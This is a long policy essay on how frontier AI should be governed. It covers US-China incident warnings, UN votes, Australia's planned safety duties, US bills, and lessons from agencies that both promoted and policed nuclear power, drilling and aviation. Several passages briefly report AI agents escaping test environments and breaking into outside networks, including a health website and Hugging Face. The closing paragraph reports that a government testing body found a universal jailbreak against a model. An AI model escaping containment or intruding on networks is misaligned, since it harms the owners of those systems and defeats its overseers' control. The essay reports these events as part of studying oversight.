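Both countries also signed the Carolina Principles at a G20 ministerial meeting. The principles discourage AI-specific laws and ask governments to rely on each sector's existing rules unless AI raises "novel considerations", according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Kratsios reportedly promoted them. A country that followed all his advice would regulate AI nationally, but mostly through laws written for other purposes. The exception for novel considerations ought to cover an agent that escapes from its test environment.

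### A warning system between rivals

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. The last official one had taken place two years earlier (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In September, Bessent and He held talks on notifying each other of AI incidents. By October, the Center on International Cooperation was calling the result a narrow deal.

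If an American company's agent broke out of a test and got into a Chinese bank's network, officials in Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation and help the bank shut the agent out. Neither government would have to show the other a model, let in a foreign inspector or agree on a safety threshold.

Some supporters of the talks want them to stay this modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries exchange technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating a treaty. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda, since a dispute over any of these could end the talks. They also want technical experts to attend alongside senior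 officials.

However, a government can only pass on what it knows. The American process for evaluating models is voluntary and incomplete, and several offices are competing to run it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In China, many ministries and security agencies have an interest in frontier AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate its risks. The warning system will work poorly if the company that caused an incident can keep quiet about it, so even this small international arrangement depends on stronger national rules.

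### Why a central body might be weak

In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) make a more careful case against a new central authority, starting with international rivalry. No world government exists to enforce agreements between states, so each has to guess whether the others will keep their word. AI makes this harder because the same breakthrough can help a country's economy and its army. A state that accepted limits while a rival cheated could fall behind both economically and militarily.

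International institutions are supposed to reduce this distrust, but many of them work badly. They have gained members since they were founded, their rules have not adapted, and their mandates overlap. For instance, several organisations write AI standards, so a company can choose the one that suits it.

Roberts and colleagues doubt that an "IAEA for AI" could overcome these problems. A treaty that fixed the agency's powers might soon be out of date. The agency would need unprecedented access to private companies, which would have strong commercial reasons to try to capture it. The original IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It also had the advantage that governments agreed on how dangerous nuclear weapons were.

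They also argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. That is debatable for frontier models, since Belfield's chip registry relies on such a bottleneck. Their objection that nobody agrees where "AI policy" begins and ends applies more to a regulator of all AI than to one that covers only the largest models.

Their alternative is to strengthen the existing loose network of organisations, which would share information, agree on common targets and divide the work among themselves. If talks stalled in one, work could continue in another. The OECD could supply expert guidance for the time being, ideally at the request of the G20, which includes China. The G20 has already delegated work on international tax to the OECD. Britain wants to develop safety standards through the G20 in 2027, which would fit this plan.

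Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as their main precedent. After the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, governments relied less on a single central agreement and encouraged companies and local authorities to act as well. Roberts and colleagues admit that some governments and companies then broke their climate pledges, and that states compete more fiercely over AI. Carbon emissions also do their damage over decades, which leaves time for gradual progress, whereas an AI agent can break into a network in an afternoon.

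Events since 2024 have partly confirmed their predictions. They saw only a slim chance that states would create several new institutions by a strongly democratic procedure, yet the General Assembly set up both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. But neither body can give orders to developers, so they were more accurate in predicting that new bodies would be weak than in predicting that there would be few.

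Roberts and colleagues want much more coordination between countries than Kratsios and the White House do, and they accept that new institutions may sometimes have to fill gaps. But like Kratsios, they believe governments should not wait for a central authority or put most of their effort into designing one.

### The November vote

UN members found it hard to agree even on a text that gave nobody new powers. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the UN's press release listed 47 abstentions, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42. By the UN's figures, 58% of the votes for and against favored the draft,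 or 43% if abstentions are included.

The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI and development, and support the panel and the Dialogue. It also opposes letting a few countries and corporations monopolise AI. The Russian site 72news reported that China, India and Brazil voted for it. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

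Many countries that voted no had other reasons. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The EU complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had taken place there. Norway voted against the draft two months after its prime minister helped launch the Call for a new international institution. The vote is therefore poor evidence that 57 countries want to leave AI to national governments, and better evidence that agreement at the UN is slow and fragile, as Roberts and colleagues would expect. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

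### Australia's plan and the American bills

Australia offers the clearest recent example of national authority. An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website, and the government considered the company's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it would legislate safety duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

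- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond when standards change

A new regulator would enforce the duties, with "significant penalties" for companies that break them. The Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise and follow developments in global standards. This design would separate the roles within one country, since neither body would build AI and the experts who understand the tests would not decide the penalties. Australia could also adopt international standards without giving an international body power over the country.

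Much remains undecided, including which companies the law will cover, what "rapidly" means and how large the penalties will be. The government also has to decide how to treat companies that report their own incidents. A developer that expects a fine for each report has a reason to report as little as possible. A parliamentary committee recommended wider limits on using voluntary disclosures against the company that made them, and the government has agreed to explore something similar.

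The United States has far more frontier developers to regulate but has not gone as far. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, and none of the three proposals is law.

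The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 off the market faster than any international body could have, which is perhaps the best practical argument for national authority. But the department's job is also to promote American business and exports. This would put pressure on a commerce secretary to approve models, since the secretary would have to answer for sales lost to a block but could announce an approval as a success. Congress could reduce this pressure by giving the regulator its own budget and a head whom the secretary could not dismiss, or by placing it in another department.

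### Countries without a laboratory

The main objection to national authority is that AI's risks extend beyond the country that regulates the developer, as Australia found. A regulator that answers only to its own citizens may also give too little weight to harm elsewhere.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model's release for more tests would cost its home country $300 million and prevent expected damage of $1 billion worldwide. The world would gain $700 million from the delay. But if only a fifth of the damage would occur at home, the delay would cost the home country $300 million and save it $200 million, so its government would allow the release.

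People in other countries would bear the remaining $800 million of damage without a vote. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). In the November debate, Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules.

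Supporters of national authority can reply that these countries have their own laws and markets. In the example, releasing the model early is worth $100 million to the home country. If other governments barred the untested model and this cost its developer more than $100 million in sales, the home government would do better to wait. Australia's plan works on this principle.

Supporters of national authority can also point out that a seat in an international organisation does not guarantee influence. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue.

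Australia has more leverage over AI developers than Zambia does, because a developer might give up a small market more readily than a large one. Small countries could gain some leverage by acting together, for example by all refusing models that had failed the same test. They would need a common standard, but each could enforce it under its own law.

A country cannot protect itself by restricting access to its market if a model's developer never sells the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not on sale, and only the American government could have made OpenAI contain them better. An international authority could not have done so if the United States had refused to join. It might still help two governments that were both willing to slow down but each afraid that the other would cheat. Each could order its own laboratories to stop, but it could prove to the other that they had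 stopped only by letting outsiders check.

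## Does holding both roles weaken safety decisions?

Long before frontier AI, governments often asked one agency both to promote a dangerous industry and to keep it safe. Supporters of separation predict that such an agency will neglect safety when it conflicts with growth, because the agency's superiors can observe growth more easily than safety, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multi-task model. If so, splitting the agency should make safety decisions stricter. Supporters of a single body predict that close contact with the industry gives the agency knowledge whose benefits outweigh the harm from its conflicting roles.

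The other two positions also imply predictions. If developers are fit to write their own standards, fear of a ruinous accident should be enough to keep an industry careful. If authority belongs with national governments, their regulators should be able to resist ministries that want growth.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built reactors and bombs itself, is the closest match to a joint AI laboratory. The other agencies in the table mainly oversaw the work of companies or governments.

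| Agency | What it promoted or ran | What it policed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission | Nuclear weapons, test reactors and commercial nuclear power | Reactor safety | Congress split it in 1974 |
| US Minerals Management Service (MMS) | Offshore oil leasing and revenue | Drilling safety | The Interior Department split it in three in 2010–11 |
| Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) | Its parent ministry promoted nuclear power | Reactor safety | A regulator outside the ministry replaced it in 2012 |
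| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Civil aviation | Aircraft and airline safety | Congress removed most of its promotional duty in 1996 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Peaceful nuclear energy | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons | It kept both roles |

### The commission that built and licensed reactors

Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a near-monopoly on nuclear technology in 1946. In 1954 it told the commission to help private companies build reactors and also to protect the public from the reactors' hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history by the AEC's successor, describes how these duties soon conflicted.

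In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, while the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved the permit in August by three votes to one. One who voted for it admitted that the commission would not ordinarily approve a permit before settling the safety questions, but said waiting might delay "a very important program". The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the advisers' report.

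The permit was conditional, so the companies still had to answer the safety questions before they could run the reactor. It began operating in the 1960s and partly melted down in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

The AEC's research budget is better evidence of neglect than this one permit. By the late 1960s its experts had realised that a meltdown in a large reactor might break through the containment building, so safety depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested properly. The AEC nevertheless moved money from testing these systems to breeder reactors, despite complaints from its advisers and regulatory staff.

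In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency coolant escaped through the break that had caused the leak. The test core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep it from the public and withheld it from the congressional committee that supervised the commission. At the time, power companies wanted faster licences and the AEC was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme.

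The AEC was also unhappy with its own study of how bad an accident could be, which estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, refuting those figures became a priority. When Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update in 1964, the new estimates were worse because reactors had become larger.

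Walker and Wellock portray an AEC that cared about safety. Its regulatory staff imposed requirements over the industry's protests, and in 1971 it proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases by a factor of about 100. Officials knew that an accident could set nuclear power back by years. This supports the prediction that fear of an accident makes an industry and its promoters careful, but only up to a point. When the danger was uncertain, AEC officials were more willing to assume that someone would solve the safety problem than that companies would build reactors without encouragement.

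#### What the split changed

After the 1956 dispute, congressional staff considered separating the AEC's roles but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. President Ford signed the split into law on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The AEC's development work later passed to the Department of Energy.

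Safety was one motive for splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which critics had compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. After the Arab oil embargo, Nixon also wanted a separate agency that could license reactors faster.

The NRC had the final say on safety, so officials who wanted more reactors could no longer overrule it as easily, but the agency's habits changed more slowly. In March 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a plant that the NRC had licensed 13 months earlier. In its chapter on *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reported that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" survived among senior staff, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. For example, the NRC was reluctant to apply new safety standards to older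 plants. One NRC commissioner told the President's Commission that the agency was still trying to nurture a growing industry.

Other failings had little to do with promoting nuclear power, and giving the NRC a single mission did not prevent them. The agency paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people who operated it, and its offices communicated badly. Similarly, moving an AI laboratory's safety staff into a new organisation would probably give them more authority without immediately changing how they think.

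### Offshore drilling and Fukushima

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and began a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated offshore drilling, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said that these "three distinct and conflicting missions" had to be divided. About a month after the explosion, the department announced that it would break up the agency (Carrigan, 2012, *Structured to Fail?*). A separate revenue office opened that October, and separate bureaus for leasing and safety followed a year later.

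Carrigan, who studies public administration, concluded in two chapters on the MMS that its conflicting duties were only part of the explanation. Politicians and the public had wanted more domestic oil. According to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book, a 1995 law encouraged deepwater drilling, and the revenue helped secure the agency's future after Congress had nearly abolished it. Politicians praised the MMS until the explosion. Congress could also have pushed a separate safety bureau toward lenient regulation by cutting its budget.

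Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, finds the multi-task problem throughout the US government. For decades the Forest Service concentrated on selling timber, which was easy to measure, and knew much less about its effects on wildlife. Congress encouraged this by asking for higher timber sales, but Biber also blames the foresters' professional culture. Splitting an agency can help with such a culture, but doesn't by itself change what the legislature wants.

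Japan's nuclear safety regulator, NISA, belonged to the economy and industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the two sides of the ministry, so an inspector who was hard on power companies might next work for officials trying to help them. In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner had calculated three years earlier that a wave could be that high, but gave NISA the estimate only four days before the tsunami. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

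The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in September 2012. It sits outside the industry ministry, and the law restricts its staff from moving to offices that promote nuclear power. It made old reactors meet new safety rules before they could restart. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under those rules.

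Stricter decisions followed Japan's split more clearly than any other. But the disaster had also turned much of the public against nuclear power, and even the old agency might have become stricter as a result.

### Aviation: a new mission and the same dependence

The FAA's founding law required it to promote civil aviation as well as regulate it. In May 1996, a plane operated by ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said the FAA had been too lenient with the airline. Congress removed most of the promotional duty that year, although the FAA must still encourage the development of civil aeronautics. In 2009, Biber still listed the FAA among agencies with conflicting goals.

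In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In each case, software pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA specialists did not fully understand the change.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying.

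Removing the FAA's promotional duty was not enough to make it strict. The agency still relied on Boeing for information, and politicians still wanted quick approvals. Weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more to manufacturers. In 2020, Congress instead gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

The crashes are also evidence against relying on a developer's fear of accidents. They cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the company had a strong financial incentive to prevent them, but its managers were also trying to keep up with Airbus and avoid expensive pilot training. An AI company competing closely with rivals could likewise underestimate a danger that would ruin it.

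### A treaty that requires separation

Nuclear power is the only industry in this group with a treaty on separating the two roles. According to a 2024 IAEA booklet, states drew up the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Article 8 requires each member to have a regulator with enough authority, skill, money and staff. Members must also take "appropriate steps" to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

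The Convention does not define "effective". Japan joined in 1995 but still created NISA inside the industry ministry in 2001. A government could argue that a separate office within a ministry was enough, since Article 8 separates functions and does not require the regulator to be outside the ministry.

The Convention also lacks a strong means of settling such an argument. Its preamble calls it an "incentive" convention and commits members to general principles, not detailed standards. Each country reports on itself, and the others discuss the reports at meetings held at least every three years. These debates are confidential, and the public summary needs everyone's agreement, so a country can keep criticism of itself out of the summary. Members who disagree about what an article means consult one another, and the Convention has no court or penalties. It covers only civil nuclear power plants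 on land.

A similar article in an AI treaty would need a test that outsiders could apply. It might bar anyone responsible for building or promoting AI from appointing the regulator's head, setting its budget or overruling its decisions.

### The agency that promotes and inspects

The IAEA, which provides the Convention's secretariat, combines roles that the Convention asks countries to separate. Its founding statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It helps countries use nuclear technology, writes safety standards, and checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It does not run or license power reactors, so its record can show whether promoting a technology weakens oversight, but not whether building it does.

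Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Promoting that technology is part of the bargain, and an agency that only inspected would have had less to offer these countries.

The IAEA's safety standards bind its own operations and the projects it assists. Countries otherwise choose whether to adopt them, and IAEA review teams visit by invitation. In 2007, one such team suggested that Japan make the independence of its nuclear regulator, NISA, clearer in law. Japan had not done so by the time of the Fukushima disaster. The IAEA, which also promotes nuclear energy, had noticed the issue but could not make Japan act on it.

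#### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material and found nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, part of it at the site they had been visiting.

The advisers who proposed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946 warned that inspectors might miss a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle. In Iraq, inspectors missed one of the country's methods, which used huge electromagnets, even though the technique was nearly 50 years old and the United States had used it in the Manhattan Project before abandoning it.

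The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear work mainly because its access was limited. Routine inspections covered the material Iraq had declared, at agreed places, so a body that only inspected would probably have missed the secret work too. The IAEA could request special inspections elsewhere, but it had not used that power to look for undeclared sites. An agency that wanted good relations with its members might have hesitated to accuse one of them, but an inspectorate that depended on the same governments for money might have hesitated too.

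The IAEA responded by seeking wider access. In May 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can add to their existing inspection arrangements. A country that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may reveal traces of undeclared material. More than 140 countries have brought protocols into force. But participation is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

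The IAEA's promotional role, which it kept throughout these reforms, has not stopped it from reporting serious breaches. In 1993 it reported North Korea to the Security Council after inspectors found discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium. Its board reported Iran in 2006 and found the country in breach of its obligations again in June 2025. In those cases, powerful members wanted strict inspections. The IAEA might behave differently if the United States were under suspicion.

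Belfield's AI agency would have a similar mix of duties. The Iraq case suggests that its inspectors would need the right to look for undeclared data centres, because removing the promotional role would not help them find one. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection that includes a study of the IAEA, recommends asking which functions AI governance needs instead of which institution to copy. Under that approach, states could adapt the Additional Protocol without copying the rest of the IAEA.

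### A comparison of 144 agencies

Case studies of disasters leave out agencies that held two roles without a disaster. Carrigan's dissertation, which became a book of the same name in 2017, compared 144 US federal agencies. The data came from the White House budget office, which rated nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008 under President George W. Bush. Carrigan took the scores for how far 1,062 programmes had achieved their goals and averaged them by agency, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

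| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies with both kinds of work scored about 9 points lower than the other agencies as a group. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. After Carrigan controlled for funding and political leaning, the gap was 9.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 17. He found a gap of the same size when he compared agencies within the same department.

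According to the Cato Institute's review, agencies with both roles scored 32% lower than pure regulators. The averages in Carrigan's dissertation show that they scored 24% lower; the 32% figure comes from dividing the gap by the lower score instead of the higher one.

One result doesn't fit well with the case for separation. In agencies with two roles, regulatory programmes scored almost the same on average as other programmes (49.0 and 48.2), but they should have scored lower if the agencies sacrificed regulation to their other work. Both kinds of work seemed to suffer. The regulatory programmes were 14 points below the average for pure regulators, while the other programmes were 8 points below the average for agencies that did not regulate. This might suggest that regulation suffers more, but with only 11 pure regulators in the sample, the difference between those gaps could easily be chance.

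Confusion about goals explained part of the shortfall. In agencies with both roles, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a later article by Carrigan, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse largely because they had to take conflicting attitudes towards the same people or companies. An AI body that asked a laboratory for free access to its newest model and also fined the laboratory would have this problem.

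The ratings are an imperfect guide to safety. They measured whether an agency met its goals, not whether the goals were strict enough. An agency that promised few inspections and carried them all out could get a good score. The raters also worked for a Republican president, and agencies with a more conservative reputation did better. Having the Interior Department's reputation rather than the Labor Department's added about 11 points to an agency's score, more than the gap between agencies with one role and those with two. Carrigan adjusted for this, but a bias that large is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

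Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always split such agencies. Two jobs can conflict and still require close coordination. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, which also sets interest rates. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued that the Fed's expertise suited it to supervising large banks. Supporters of keeping the roles together added that supervision gave the Fed data useful for monetary policy. Congress left supervision with the Fed but created a senior post to give that role more weight, and moved consumer protection to a new bureau with its own head.

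Biber likewise thinks that splitting agencies is often impractical. Separate agencies for logging, mining and recreation on the same land would still have to agree on who could use each valley, and a new agency to coordinate them would face the same conflicts. One agency could instead keep both roles while a second agency watches over the neglected one. The second agency might only publish comments, which takes little effort but is easy to ignore. Or it might have the power to block decisions, as American wildlife officials in effect can when a federal project threatens an endangered species. Blocking works better but leads to more lawsuits and delay. For a joint AI laboratory, a blocking power would mean that an outside body could veto releases, even if the laboratory wrote the first draft of its own standard.

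### Agencies split after disasters

Governments usually split an agency after something has gone badly wrong, which makes it hard to tell whether the split helped. Suppose each of 20 safety agencies has a one in ten chance of a disaster in any decade, whether or not it has a second role. On average, two will have a disaster in a given decade. If governments then split those two, there is an 81% chance that neither will have another disaster in the next decade, which would make the reform look successful even though it had no effect.

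Investigators can also find a conflict of interest in almost any failed agency if they look for one. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), Carrigan warned against the urge to reorganise after a disaster.

The comparison of 144 agencies avoids choosing cases because they involved disasters, but it has another selection problem because Congress did not assign second roles at random. Congress may have given them to agencies with unusually difficult work, which would make combining roles look worse than it is. Carrigan points out a bias in the other direction. If governments had already split the worst combined agencies, those left in the data would be better than average, and combining roles would be more harmful than it appears.

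These objections apply less to the AEC. Congress split the agency without a catastrophe prompting it, and the evidence against it comes from its own budgets and records. The AEC moved money away from safety tests and hid an unwelcome result while it was trying to win support for a new reactor. This is close to what the multi-task model predicts for a body that both builds a technology and judges its safety. The evidence on Japan and the MMS is more ambiguous, and the evidence on the IAEA suggests that an agency can promote a technology and still report serious breaches.

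### Separate but still under pressure

The NRC has been legally separate from the promotion of nuclear power for more than 50 years. In June 2025 President Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who had said publicly that its independence was important. More than 400 people have left the agency since Trump took office, according to *DOGE goes nuclear*, a ProPublica investigation published by Grist. The administration wants more nuclear power, partly for AI data centres. In a meeting about reactor licensing, an official brought in by the administration told Energy Department staff to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

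A May 2025 executive order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and enforces the deadline by restricting the fees it can collect, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). Anyone can see whether the NRC has met a deadline, but a hurried safety review may look the same as a careful one until something fails. The multi-task problem can therefore return inside a separate regulator.

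Ho Nieh, chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argues that regulators must act faster to meet growing demand for power and that independence does not mean isolation (Acharya, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, 2026). The agency now lets companies reuse safety data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. Critics fear that this could bypass independent oversight, but the NRC says it will still evaluate each application itself (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*).

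Faster licensing is not necessarily less safe. A regulator whose only mission is safety takes the blame for accidents but seldom for useful plants that nobody builds, so it can become too cautious, as some critics think the NRC did. But a government that can dismiss commissioners and tie the agency's income to speed has considerable influence over how much caution the agency considers enough.

An international AI standards body would be harder for one impatient government to control in this way, provided its members shared the power to set its budget and appoint its experts.

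## Can a body that builds no AI know enough and act in time?

Even an independent regulator with a secure budget will fail if it does not understand what it regulates. Supporters of a combined body and supporters of industry standards argue that outsiders know too little about frontier models and act too slowly. Supporters of separation reply that governments can get access to the models, hire qualified staff and use quicker procedures than ISO's. Britain, the United States and the EU have tried this, with mixed results.

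### Counting models against one standards project

SC 42 has probably used less than half of the 36 months allowed for ISO/IEC 42119-8, its document on testing generative AI. In the six months to 18 November 2026, three American developers released at least 11 models.

| Developer | Models | Release in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | June |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September |
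| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September |
| Google DeepMind | Four models, ending with Gemini 4 Neon | The seven weeks to 18 November |

The September dates come from ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and the Google DeepMind count comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. At that pace, the three companies would release 66 models in 36 months. The true figure could be higher, because the table leaves out other developers and intermediate versions such as Claude Fable 5.1. It could also be lower, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and late 2026 may have been unusually busy.

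How much the models change matters more than how many there are. In May 2026, AISI estimated that the models' ability on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Six months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Over a 36-month project, ability would grow about 23-fold at the earlier rate and about 200-fold at the later one. A numerical limit based on the earlier estimate would have been badly wrong before a committee finished its first draft. The two newest models were above even the faster trend, though AISI did not know whether later models would be too.

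A standard can also become outdated after it is published. ISO and IEC committees typically revise a standard every five years, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out, although they can start sooner. After five years of AI progress, a requirement to keep complete test logs would probably still be useful, but a list of hacking tasks would be out of date.

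### Nine months for Europe's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows that people outside the laboratories can write detailed rules much faster. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, began work on it on 30 September 2024 and consulted companies, researchers and campaign groups. The EU published it on 10 July 2025, the news site Arab48 reported. The work took a little over nine months, a quarter of the time that ISO and IEC allow, but still missed the AI Act's deadline by ten weeks. The code did not need approval in a ballot of national standards bodies, which saved time but also means it has no formal standing outside the EU.

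The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. It gives them a way to meet the Act's requirements to test for misuse, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from cyberattack.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed nothing, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties whether or not they sign, so Meta has to show that it complies in another way.

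Those duties began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could punish violations. In that year its AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which remain its preferred first step, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these fail, the office can now demand information or access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

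The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about twenty others received questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, monitoring after release and independent evaluation.

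In mid-October the Commission was still reviewing the answers, and Anthropic and OpenAI had released five more models since it sent the questions. Enforcement has therefore been slower than drafting so far, although the office may get faster with practice. The office also started at a disadvantage. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

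The AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford and a confidential channel for whistleblowers to help it judge what companies tell it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it may not have enough people to use them. The group Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

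### What government testers have found

Britain's AISI builds no frontier models, but it has found serious faults in models built by others. When it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI had missed this method, although it knew far more about the model than AISI did. The method also worked when the model acted as an agent over several steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

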